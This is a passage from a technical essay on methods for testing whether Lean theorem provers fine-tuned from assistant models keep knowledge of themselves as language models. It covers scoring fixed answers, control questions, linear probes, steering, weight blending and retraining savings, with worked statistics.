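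Asking for a single letter is also unreliable. In *MathAdv*, Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026) gave provers 293 multiple-choice questions about which theorem or idea would help with a maths problem. The provers were told to answer with one letter in parentheses, and only an exact match counted as correct. They were also given 81 problems that required a short mathematical answer, with up to five attempts at each.

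| Model | Multiple choice | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, base | 53.1% | 25.9% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 32.5% | 32.1% |
| The same, after reinforcement learning | 33.9% | 37.0% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 21.2% | 4.9% |

Fine-tuning cut DeepSeek's multiple-choice score by about 20 points but didn't lower its short-answer score, so the model could evidently still do some maths outside Lean. It may have forgotten which theorems are useful, or stopped replying with a letter in the required form. Exact matching marks the answer wrong in either case. Goedel-Prover-SFT, which started from the same base model, scored about the same as random guessing, assuming every question had five options like the published example.

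### Comparing the probabilities of fixed answers

A tester who has the weights can question the prover without having it write an answer. A language model assigns a probability to any text that could follow a prompt, so the tester can supply several answers and calculate which is most likely. Even if the prover would start writing Lean 99.9% of the time, this method still compares the English answers within the remaining 0.1%.

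The score of an answer a after a prompt x is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

L(a | x) = Σⱼ log P(aⱼ | x, a₁, …, aⱼ₋₁)

Each extra token makes the sum more negative, so raw scores favour short answers. The usual correction divides by n(a), the number of characters in the answer:

length-corrected score = L(a | x) / n(a)

Another correction, pointwise mutual information (PMI), subtracts the answer's score after a neutral prompt x₀, such as the bare word "Answer:":

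PMI score = L(a | x) − L(a | x₀)

This measures how much the question itself raises the probability of the answer. *Surface Form Competition* (2021) recommends a version of it because different wordings of a correct answer split the probability among them. For a prover, "a language model" would share its probability with "an AI", "a chatbot" and "an AI assistant", while the wrong answer might have fewer alternative wordings.

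These invented numbers show how a correction can reverse the result:

| Score | "a language model" | "a person" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw, after "What are you? I am" | −6.0 | −4.5 |
| Divided by length (16 and 8 characters) | −0.38 | −0.56 |
| Raw, after a neutral prompt | −11.0 | −7.0 |
| PMI | 5.0 | 2.5 |

"A person" scores higher in the raw comparison, but "a language model" scores higher in both corrected ones. The tester should therefore choose a correction before seeing any results.

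Comparing the prover with its starting checkpoint doesn't remove the length problem. Suppose Lean training lowers the log-probability of every English token by 0.5. A four-token answer then loses 2 points and a two-token answer loses 1, so the raw scores shift towards the shorter answer even though nothing specific to the self has changed.

Length correction favors "yes" over "no" because "yes" has one more character, as *OLMES* (2024) points out. If both have a log-probability of −2, their corrected scores are −0.67 and −1, so a model with no preference would get "Are you an AI?" right. Half of the yes/no questions should therefore have "no" as the right answer. Dividing by tokens instead of characters makes the result depend on how each model splits text into tokens, as *Beyond Metrics* (2024) explains. This hardly matters when comparing Qwen3-8B with its prover, but it could distort a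 comparison between Qwen and DeepSeek provers.

Lettered options avoid the length problem but require the model to connect each letter with the text beside it. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) found that scoring the full answers worked better for models with 2 billion parameters, while lettered options became more competitive at 7 billion and above. The provers in the table all have at least 7 billion parameters, so it would make sense to try both. Such choices can greatly affect the results. In one example, two setups that differed in this and several other ways ranked the same six models in largely opposite orders.

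Accuracy also hides gradual changes. With s for the score of each answer, Qian and colleagues describe a measure that shows them:

P(right answer | listed answers) = exp(s of right answer) / Σ exp(s of each listed answer)

A prover could go from 99% to 51% on this measure without losing any accuracy, because the right answer would still be ahead.

### Ways to ask a model that expects Lean

Solved examples before the question can make a prover less likely to treat it as a theorem. Qian and colleagues found that five examples gave consistently useful results, and *Global PIQA* (2025) warns that base models can struggle to rate fixed answers without examples. The examples should be about ordinary facts, such as the capital of Peru, because an example about AI could give away the answer. But five trivia questions in a row may look like a quiz for people, and the model might continue as a human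 contestant. Running the test with and without examples would show how much this matters.

The tester can also write the start of the reply, to get past the point where the prover would normally begin its code. "I am" works as an opening, but "I am a" rules out the answer "an AI", and "As an AI" already contains the answer. If the model normally reasons before it answers, the opening should come after the reasoning section.

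A third option is to let the prover answer in Lean, which can store ordinary text as a string:

```lean
/-- The capital of France. -/
def capitalOfFrance : String := "Paris"

/-- Whether a person or a language model is writing this file. -/
def writer : String := "
```

The prompt stops inside the last string, and the tester compares the probabilities of "a language model" and "a person" as the next words. This format is close to what a prover usually completes, and the line about France also serves as a solved example. But people wrote most of the Lean files in a typical model's pretraining data, so "a person" is a reasonable guess about the author of any Lean file. If the starting checkpoint also favors "a person", the question can't measure a loss of self-knowledge.

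Some provers' usual prompts ask for a proof plan in English, and a question about the prover itself could go there, but extra English may make a prover perform worse. When Yuan and colleagues added English hints to Lean problems, two general DeepSeek models solved more of them, while Goedel-Prover-SFT and a related version solved substantially fewer. Asking about an ordinary fact in the same place would show whether the prover can answer any question there.

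Whichever method the tester uses, the system prompt must not contain the answer. Even a role like the one in Kimina-Prover's recommended prompt could influence the reply, so it is safest to leave the system prompt empty and check the complete input for a default one. The tester can also insert a false identity as a check. If the prover adopts it immediately, its other answers may also depend heavily on the prompt.

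The wording of the question needs to vary too. Chen and colleagues got the fewest claims of a deeper identity when they framed the prompt as a conversation with a model's developers, and they concluded that a single reply is not a reliable measure. Averaging over several wordings reduces the influence of any one unusual result.

### Sample questions and their controls

Each question about the prover needs a control question of similar form and difficulty. The table gives one example for each part of a self-model:

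| Part of the self-model | Test question | Fixed answers | Control question |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge about AI systems | In pretraining, a language model learns to predict | the next token / the next user | A barometer measures (air pressure / wind speed) |
| Self-attribution | Are you a language model or a person? I am | a language model / a person | Is ChatGPT a language model or a person? ChatGPT is |
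| Knowledge of its own abilities and limits | Given 32 attempts at this theorem, would you find a proof that Lean accepts? | yes / no | The same question about a typical Lean prover |
| Recognition of its own output | Which of these two proofs did you write? | the first / the second | Which of these two proofs did another named prover write? |

The control question for self-attribution is about ChatGPT. It requires the same knowledge and has the same answer, but the model doesn't have to apply the fact to itself. If the prover gets both questions wrong, it may have lost some knowledge about AI systems, or it may be unable to handle this kind of question. If it also gets the ChatGPT question wrong but correctly answers one about an ordinary fact, such as how barometers work, the problem is probably with the topic of AI rather than with questions in general.

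The control questions should be about as hard for the starting checkpoint as the questions about itself. Otherwise, the checkpoint might get one group right with high confidence and the other only by a small margin, and the same disturbance from Lean training would cause more errors in the second group.

Some control questions should also have "a person" as the right answer, such as a question about a living mathematician. Otherwise, a prover that gave "a language model" the higher probability after every question would get a perfect score. Goedel-Prover-V2's high score for declining irrelevant functions was similarly inflated.

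### A worked example

Suppose a tester has 200 questions about the model itself and 200 matched questions about other AI systems. The accuracies below are invented:

| Questions | Starting checkpoint | Prover | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the model itself | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
| About other AI systems | 92% | 58% | 34 points |

The fall from 90% to 55% looks like serious damage to the self-model. But the control questions fell almost as much, and the self-specific loss is only the difference between the two:

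self-specific loss = (90 − 55) − (92 − 58) = 1 point

With p for the accuracy in each of the four cells and n for the number of questions in each, the standard error is:

SE = √[Σ p(1 − p) / n] = √[(0.0900 + 0.2475 + 0.0736 + 0.2436) / 200] ≈ 0.057

The standard error is 5.7 points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to 12 points. The test would rule out a self-specific loss of 30 points but not one of 10. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 1,050 questions per cell.

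The formula assumes that every result is independent, but both models answer the same questions, which makes the comparison more precise. If the prover never got a question right that its starting checkpoint got wrong, the standard error would be about 4.8 points.

The other problem is more serious. A model knows few facts about itself, so many of the 200 questions would be rewordings of one another, and a prover that fails one version is likely to fail the rest. With m wordings of each fact and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance increases by this factor:

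variance factor = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 20 facts, 10 wordings of each and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7 and the standard error rises from 5.7 to about 11 points. Expanding the test to 1,050 questions about the same 20 facts would lower the standard error only to about 10 points. Adding questions about new facts would help much more. These could include consequences of being a language model, such as having no birthplace, and some could come from the Situational Awareness Dataset.

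### Failing to answer and not knowing

In the worked example, the prover may retain as much knowledge as its starting checkpoint but, after Lean training, be worse at answering this kind of question on any topic. If its accuracy on the same facts rose to 88% when it answered inside a Lean string, most of the earlier loss in accuracy would have been a failure to answer.

To conclude that a prover doesn't know a fact about itself, a tester would want to see it fail in several formats while still getting ordinary facts right in those formats. Even then, a linear probe might find the fact in its activations, so behavioural failures are evidence of erasure but not proof.

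A right answer can also mislead, because the starting checkpoint may have learned the phrase "I am a language model" from fine-tuning, and the prover may still prefer it only because the words often appear together. Questions about consequences are harder to answer with a stock phrase. "Could you have shaken Euler's hand?" requires the prover to use the fact that it is a language model, but the answer is also "no" for any living person. "Could two copies of you work on different theorems at the same time?" is a better test because a person would answer "no". If a prover says it is a language model but answers the other questions as a person would, it has probably kept the phrase but little other knowledge of itself.

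The phrase still has some value as evidence. A prover is very unlikely to learn it from Lean proofs, so its survival would show that Lean training had left some of the assistant's self-description intact.

### Whether a prover can predict its own results

Knowledge of abilities needs a different comparison, because a correct prediction about oneself may come from knowing about AI systems in general. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with 12 model configurations from six developers. For each of nine evaluations, they measured how often a model did something under different conditions. In one, for example, they measured how often it abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, separately for each academic subject. They then correlated these rates with predictions from several sources:

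| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own earlier results | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same earlier results | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact items but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, given the exact items | 0.35 |
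| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The best predictor of a model's behaviour was the average behaviour of other models, which can be calculated without asking the tested model anything. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer in any subject, while the average behaviour of other models correlated with its actual results at 0.37.

When models were given the exact items, their predictions also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own, with correlations of 0.25 for other models and 0.27 for themselves. On evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Larger, newer models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

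These results make it risky to treat a sensible self-report as self-knowledge. A prover's report that it is good at algebra and bad at topology might be correct because the same is true of most Lean provers. The results are much less informative about self-attribution, since the study tested predictions of behaviour and included no questions asking the models what they were.

A similar experiment with provers would first measure how often each of several provers solves each theorem. The tester would then use the probability of "yes" as the prover's prediction and check whether it adds anything to the other provers' average. A partial correlation does this:

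r(prediction, own | others) = (r_po − r_pa × r_oa) / √[(1 − r_pa²)(1 − r_oa²)]

Here r_po is the correlation between the prover's prediction and its own results, r_pa is that between its prediction and the other provers' average, and r_oa is that between its own results and the same average. If these are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.85, the partial correlation is only 0.01, so the seemingly good prediction reflects which theorems are hard for all the provers.

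Blandfort and Pawar found that the models' predictions from exact items kept a partial correlation of 0.12, but caution that even this could come from the models reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge.

They also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour and found that the training changed the behaviour, so the new self-descriptions partly described the old model. A prover's self-model could be similarly outdated. If Goedel-Prover-V2 still predicted that it would fail most MiniF2F problems, as Qwen3-32B does, its answers would match Qwen3's abilities better than its own. This inaccurate prediction would be fairly good evidence that part of Qwen3's self-model had survived, provided that the prover predicted more success when asked about Lean provers in general.

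## Measuring self-knowledge from activations, merged weights and retraining

Answer probabilities come from the end of a model's computation, so they may not reveal a fact that a prover represents in its earlier layers but doesn't use. A tester with the weights can also search the activations for such a fact, blend the prover's weights with those of its starting checkpoint, or retrain the prover briefly and count how many examples it needs to recover the fact. Researchers have tried all three methods on other kinds of knowledge.

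### Reading activations with a linear probe

While a model reads a prompt, every layer computes a long list of numbers, h, for each token. A linear probe converts one such list into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here w · h is a weighted sum of the activations and b is a constant. The function σ maps their sum to a number between 0 and 1, so 2 becomes 0.88 and −2 becomes 0.12. Training the probe means choosing w and b while the language model stays fixed.

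To look for a self-model in Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, a tester could proceed as follows:

1. Write several hundred pairs of texts that end in the same sentence, such as "You have never been to Paris." In one text of each pair, "you" is the model. In the other, it is a character in a story or a different AI system.
2. Run most of the pairs through Qwen3-8B, the starting checkpoint, and train a probe at each layer to tell the two kinds of text apart.
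3. Run the remaining pairs through the prover and apply the same probes, with w and b unchanged.

If the prover still distinguishes text about itself from text about others, the probes should work almost as well on it as they did on Qwen3-8B. If Lean training removed the distinction, the probes should do no better than chance.

This would not show that the prover represents itself as an AI. To test that, the tester could train a second probe to separate AI systems from people, using texts about other subjects, and then apply it to the texts about the model. The probe's training examples would not label the model as either, so if the probe classified it as an AI, that result would have to come from the model's activations or from the wording of the texts. Running the same texts through Qwen3-8B-Base would show how much of the result was present before assistant training.

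In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) moved probes between the base and post-trained versions of six models, including Qwen3-8B. The probes detected whether a person or an AI had written a German text. The results are in d′, a measure of how well a score separates two groups. A d′ of 0 means chance performance, and a d′ of 1 means that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other 76% of the time.

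Moving a probe to the other version of the model lowered the probe's score by at most 0.15 on average at the tokens of the text itself. At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, the average drop in the upper third of the layers was between 0.7 and 1.9. Post-training apparently changed how the models turned the information into an answer much more than whether they had it. However, many of the probes on the text were already at the maximum score, which could hide small losses.

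A tester should therefore probe a prover's activations both at the sentence about the prover and where the answer forms. If the probe works only at the sentence, that looks like suppression.

A probe that fails everywhere is harder to interpret, because the information may have moved to a different direction in the activations. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B represented their own uncertainty in nearly perpendicular directions, at least when the base version read web pages and the post-trained version read its own answers. A probe trained on one version would probably have failed on the other, even though both had the information. Training a new probe on the prover addresses this but creates another problem.

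### Controls for probes

A new probe has thousands of adjustable weights, so it might memorise the examples instead of finding something the prover represents. Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). A control task replaces the real labels with random ones that only the probe can learn. For example, the tester could assign "heads" or "tails" to each name in the texts and keep that label wherever the name appears. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, the useful figure is then the difference:

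selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that scores 92% on the real task and 88% on the control task has a selectivity of 4 points, so its high accuracy is weak evidence about what the activations encode. If it scored 55% on the control task, its selectivity would be 37 points.

Random labels don't rule out every shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position in a text, so that position alone can't explain a high score. A test of self-knowledge could shuffle labels among texts with the same pronoun and chat markers.

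A probe could also rely on word choice alone. In Laubrock's experiments, a classifier that used only word frequencies separated human from AI chat messages with a d′ of 1.73, better than the typical probe's 1.35. Pairs that end in the same sentence reduce this problem, but their earlier sentences still differ, so the test should include a word-frequency classifier.

A probe can also fail when the type of text changes. Probes trained on newspaper articles separated chat messages in the wrong direction in Gemma 3 and Qwen3, with a d′ of about −0.5. This is a serious risk for a probe trained on text about ChatGPT and Euler and then applied to "you". The probe should first correctly classify AI systems and people outside its training data in second-person texts.

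### Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can read information that has no effect on the model's behaviour, so a tester has to change the signal to find out whether it matters. Asvin G. and Lindsey could easily read a model's uncertainty from its activations, but pushing the activations along the corresponding directions barely changed how uncertain the model's output was.

Steering adds a direction v to the activations while the model runs:

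h → h + αv

The direction is often the average activation when a trait is present minus the average when it is absent, and α sets the strength. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) applied this method to disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI". In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the disclaimer direction raised the share of answers with a disclaimer from 52% to 70%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 25%. A random direction of the same size had little effect.

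The random direction behaved differently in Qwen2.5-7B, where it lowered the rate of disclaimers by 25 percentage points, compared with 10 for subtracting the disclaimer direction. Maczan has no confirmed explanation. The result is relevant to provers because several come from Qwen models, and it suggests comparing each direction with many random ones. Laubrock used 50 random directions and 50 differences between random halves of the data.

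A more precise edit replaces only the part of the activations that carries the signal. In each layer, Li and colleagues took the eight directions that best distinguished a model's own message from the same text in a user's message, and replaced the values along them with those from the user's message. In all seven configurations they edited, the models almost stopped claiming their own messages, but still answered at least 93% of unrelated questions correctly. The edits could also change which role a model took in a guessing game that depended on who had written a message, even though the model was never asked who wrote it. These models evidently used the signal for more than producing a stock phrase.

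The same kind of edit could test a prover that still prefers "a language model" to "a person". Removing the self-related direction should weaken that preference without affecting its answer about ChatGPT. But if the prover's self-knowledge is suppressed, removing the direction may change nothing, because the prover isn't using it.

Patching copies activations from one model into another at chosen layers and tokens. Laubrock did this with Apertus, an 8-billion-parameter model whose fine-tuned version could no longer tell human-written textbook summaries from AI-written ones (d′ −0.04, against 0.43 for the base model). Halfway through the network, copying the base model's activations for the question after the summary raised the fine-tuned model's d′ to 0.41, while copying those for the summary itself didn't help. The summary's activations made some difference in earlier layers, so a tester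 should try patching at many depths.

Patching is harder to interpret for self-knowledge than for Laubrock's task, because the evidence in that task was in the text, whereas a model has to get the fact that it is an AI from its weights. If activations from Qwen3-8B make the prover answer correctly, those activations may already contain the answer. If Qwen3-8B answers correctly with the prover's activations, its own later layers may have supplied the answer. Repeating the second experiment with activations from Qwen3-8B-Base would help test this. If Qwen3-8B did just as well with those, its success with the prover's activations would be little evidence about the prover.

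### Looking for the assistant direction

*The Assistant Axis* offers a ready-made direction to test, and one of the models it covers is Qwen3-32B, the starting checkpoint of the larger Goedel-Prover-V2. *The Assistant Axis* has each model answer questions as itself and in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and takes the difference:

assistant direction = average activation as itself − average activation in other roles

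This direction affects what Qwen3-32B claims to be. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, the model normally said that Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant end, it named São Paulo as its birthplace.

A prover might not write usable answers in 275 roles, but the tester could run Qwen3-32B's answers through the prover and record its activations. The researchers did something similar with Gemma 2 27B, running the post-trained version's answers through the base version. The main directions that separated the roles were nearly identical in the two versions.

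If base models already have much of this structure, finding it in a prover isn't evidence of an assistant's self-model. Steering would be more informative, because it made base models sound like helpful people, and the link between the assistant and being an AI seems to form later in training. The tester could steer the prover towards the assistant end and compare the probabilities of "a consultant" and "a language model" after "I am". If this raised the probability of "a language model" more than steering in random directions did, it would suggest that the link had survived.

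The direction may vary with the kind of prompt. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) measured it in Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Cosine similarity to the English direction, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.378 to 0.911. If the direction varies this much within one model, a weak match between a prover and Qwen3's English direction doesn't show that the prover has lost the direction.

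### Blending the prover with its starting checkpoint

The blending experiment that Chung and colleagues ran on tool use would also work for self-knowledge. The tester would ask each blend of the prover and Qwen3-8B questions about itself and matched questions about other things. For each set of questions, the tester would record the share of Qwen3-8B in the blend at which accuracy reached the midpoint between the two models' scores.

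Suppose that the other answers reach the halfway point at 30% Qwen3-8B. The result for self-attribution could then mean several things:

- **Around 30%:** One shared barrier, such as the habit of answering everything in Lean, probably blocked both.
- **Around 60%:** Lean training probably damaged self-attribution more than question answering in general.
- **Around 10%:** Self-attribution was probably closer to the surface than other answers.

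The weakness of this test is easiest to see by splitting the prover's weights into parts. Let B be the weights of Qwen3-8B-Base, A the change from assistant training and L the change from Lean training. The prover's weights are then B + A + L, and with t as the other model's share, an ordinary weighted average gives:

| Prover blended with | Weights of the blend |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | B + A + (1 − t)L |
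| Qwen3-8B-Base | B + (1 − t)A + (1 − t)L |

Blending a prover's weights with those of Qwen3-8B only scales down the change made by Lean training. Correct self-attribution, like tool use, therefore has to return as the blend approaches Qwen3-8B, whether Lean training had suppressed it or erased it. The only informative result is whether it returns earlier or later than correct answers to other questions, and even a late return doesn't show whether it had been suppressed or erased.

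Blending the prover's weights with the base model's is a stricter test because the base model probably has little tendency to identify itself as a language model. If some blend called itself a language model much more reliably than either the base model or the prover, the most likely source would be something the prover had kept from assistant training. If no blend did, that would be only weak evidence that the prover had kept nothing, because blending with the base model also shrinks the weight changes made by assistant training.

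Even a success would need checking, because a mixture of two models can behave unlike either of them. Laubrock also combined the lower layers of one version of a model with the upper layers of another. When the first eight layers came from the fine-tuned Apertus and the rest from its base version, d′ on the textbook summaries was −0.50, well below that of either version alone. The mixtures stayed close to the original versions on true-or-false factual questions, which both versions answered well. Answers near chance may be easier to disturb, and a damaged prover's answers about itself could well be near chance. A result that appears at only one value of t would therefore be weak evidence.

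### Retraining and the savings measure

If a prover still has self-knowledge, it should need less training to show it than a model that has to learn it from scratch. To test this, a researcher would fine-tune the prover and a base model that never had assistant training, such as Qwen3-8B-Base, on the same few ordinary conversations. These would cover topics such as recipes or train journeys, and the speaker would never say or imply what it is. After every few examples, both models would answer the same questions about themselves.

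Let N be the number of examples a model needs to reach a fixed score, such as 80% correct. The prover's advantage is:

savings = 1 − N(prover) / N(control)

If the prover needs 50 examples and the base model needs 400, the savings are 1 − 50/400 = 0.875, meaning the prover needs 87.5% fewer examples. Savings of zero mean the prover has no advantage. Savings can also be negative, because retraining has to overcome the prover's tendency to write Lean. A prover with an intact self-model could still need 600 examples, which would make its savings −0.5.

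The tester should therefore calculate savings for ordinary questions too. If the prover needs 40 examples to learn to answer them and the base model needs 200, the savings are 0.8. Most of the 0.875 on self-attribution would then reflect faster learning of question answering in general, an advantage the prover could have kept from assistant training without keeping a self-model. If savings on ordinary questions were only 0.1, the 0.875 would be much stronger evidence that the prover kept a self-model.

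The conversations used for retraining must not come from Qwen3, because subliminal learning could then restore the self-description that the test is meant to detect. The base model shares Qwen3's ancestry and might pick up the same traits, but perhaps not at the same rate, so comparing the two retrained models might not cancel the effect. Conversations between people avoid this problem, although remarks such as "when I was at school" could teach both models to answer as a person.

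In another experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and 1,994 questions, with correct answers, about who had written a news article. The model became better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its judgments of chat messages became worse than chance. Probe results on the texts changed little. A small amount of data can therefore change how a model turns information into answers.

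The base model also starts with some relevant knowledge, since Šekrst's base model could already write as an AI in a story about a chatbot. If this kind of knowledge let the control learn from only 60 examples, a prover that needed 50 would have savings of just 0.17. Savings can therefore be low because the control learned quickly, even if the prover had lost little.

Combining retraining with a probe would make the result more convincing. The tester would find the self-related direction in the prover before retraining, retrain the prover until it again answered questions about itself correctly, and then remove that direction. If the prover lost those answers but could still answer ordinary questions, the lost answers would depend on information that was there before the retraining.

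### A study with matched fine-tuning

A recent study of proof repair shows how to give several models the same training. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, built 260,000 examples of broken Lean proofs paired with corrected versions. They fine-tuned one general model and two provers on them through LoRA with identical settings, using each model's own tokenizer to format the prompts. All versions of a theorem went into either the training set or the test set, never both. The table gives the share of 1,835 broken proofs that each model repaired in one attempt:

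| Model | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 1.1% | 27.4% | 26.3 |
| Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B | 11.1% | 31.9% | 20.8 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 15.5% | 34.6% | 19.1 |

The general model started with the least skill and gained the most, so a large gain is not a sign of hidden knowledge. Final scores also don't measure how quickly each model learned, so a savings test would need scores from throughout training. Wang and colleagues stopped training each model when it no longer improved on separate validation data, so the models may have seen different numbers of examples.

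A test of self-knowledge would also need a closer comparison model than Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which is half the size of the two provers, isn't the model that Goedel-Prover-V2-8B was trained from, and has had assistant training itself. Qwen3-8B-Base would be better. Putting Qwen3-8B-Base through the full Goedel recipe first would be better still, though it would take much more compute. The resulting prover would differ from Goedel-Prover-V2-8B mainly in not having started as an assistant, so if Goedel-Prover-V2-8B were better at learning to describe itself, that advantage would be hard to explain in any other way.

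### What combinations of results would mean

The interpretations in the table assume that the prover does well when tested on ordinary facts with the same methods. Otherwise, a poor result on self-knowledge could come from general damage to the prover or a faulty test.

| Reading | Activations | Merged weights | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Probes work on the starting checkpoint and the prover | Self-attribution returns with other answers or earlier | Savings are clearly higher for self-attribution than for ordinary questions, and removing the old direction undoes the recovery |
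| Erased | Probes work on the starting checkpoint, but neither old nor new probes work on the prover | Self-attribution returns later than other answers | Savings for self-attribution are near zero, although the prover learns to answer ordinary questions quickly |
| Never present | Probes find no selective signal in the starting checkpoint or the prover | No blend with the starting checkpoint attributes correctly | Savings for self-attribution are near zero, and the starting checkpoint learns no faster than the control |
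| Undecided: readable but perhaps unused | Probes work on the prover, but changing the signal has no effect, even after retraining | Self-attribution returns with other answers | Savings are about the same for both kinds of question |
| Undecided: perhaps stored in a form that linear probes miss | Probes work only on the starting checkpoint | Self-attribution returns at any point | Savings are clearly higher for self-attribution |
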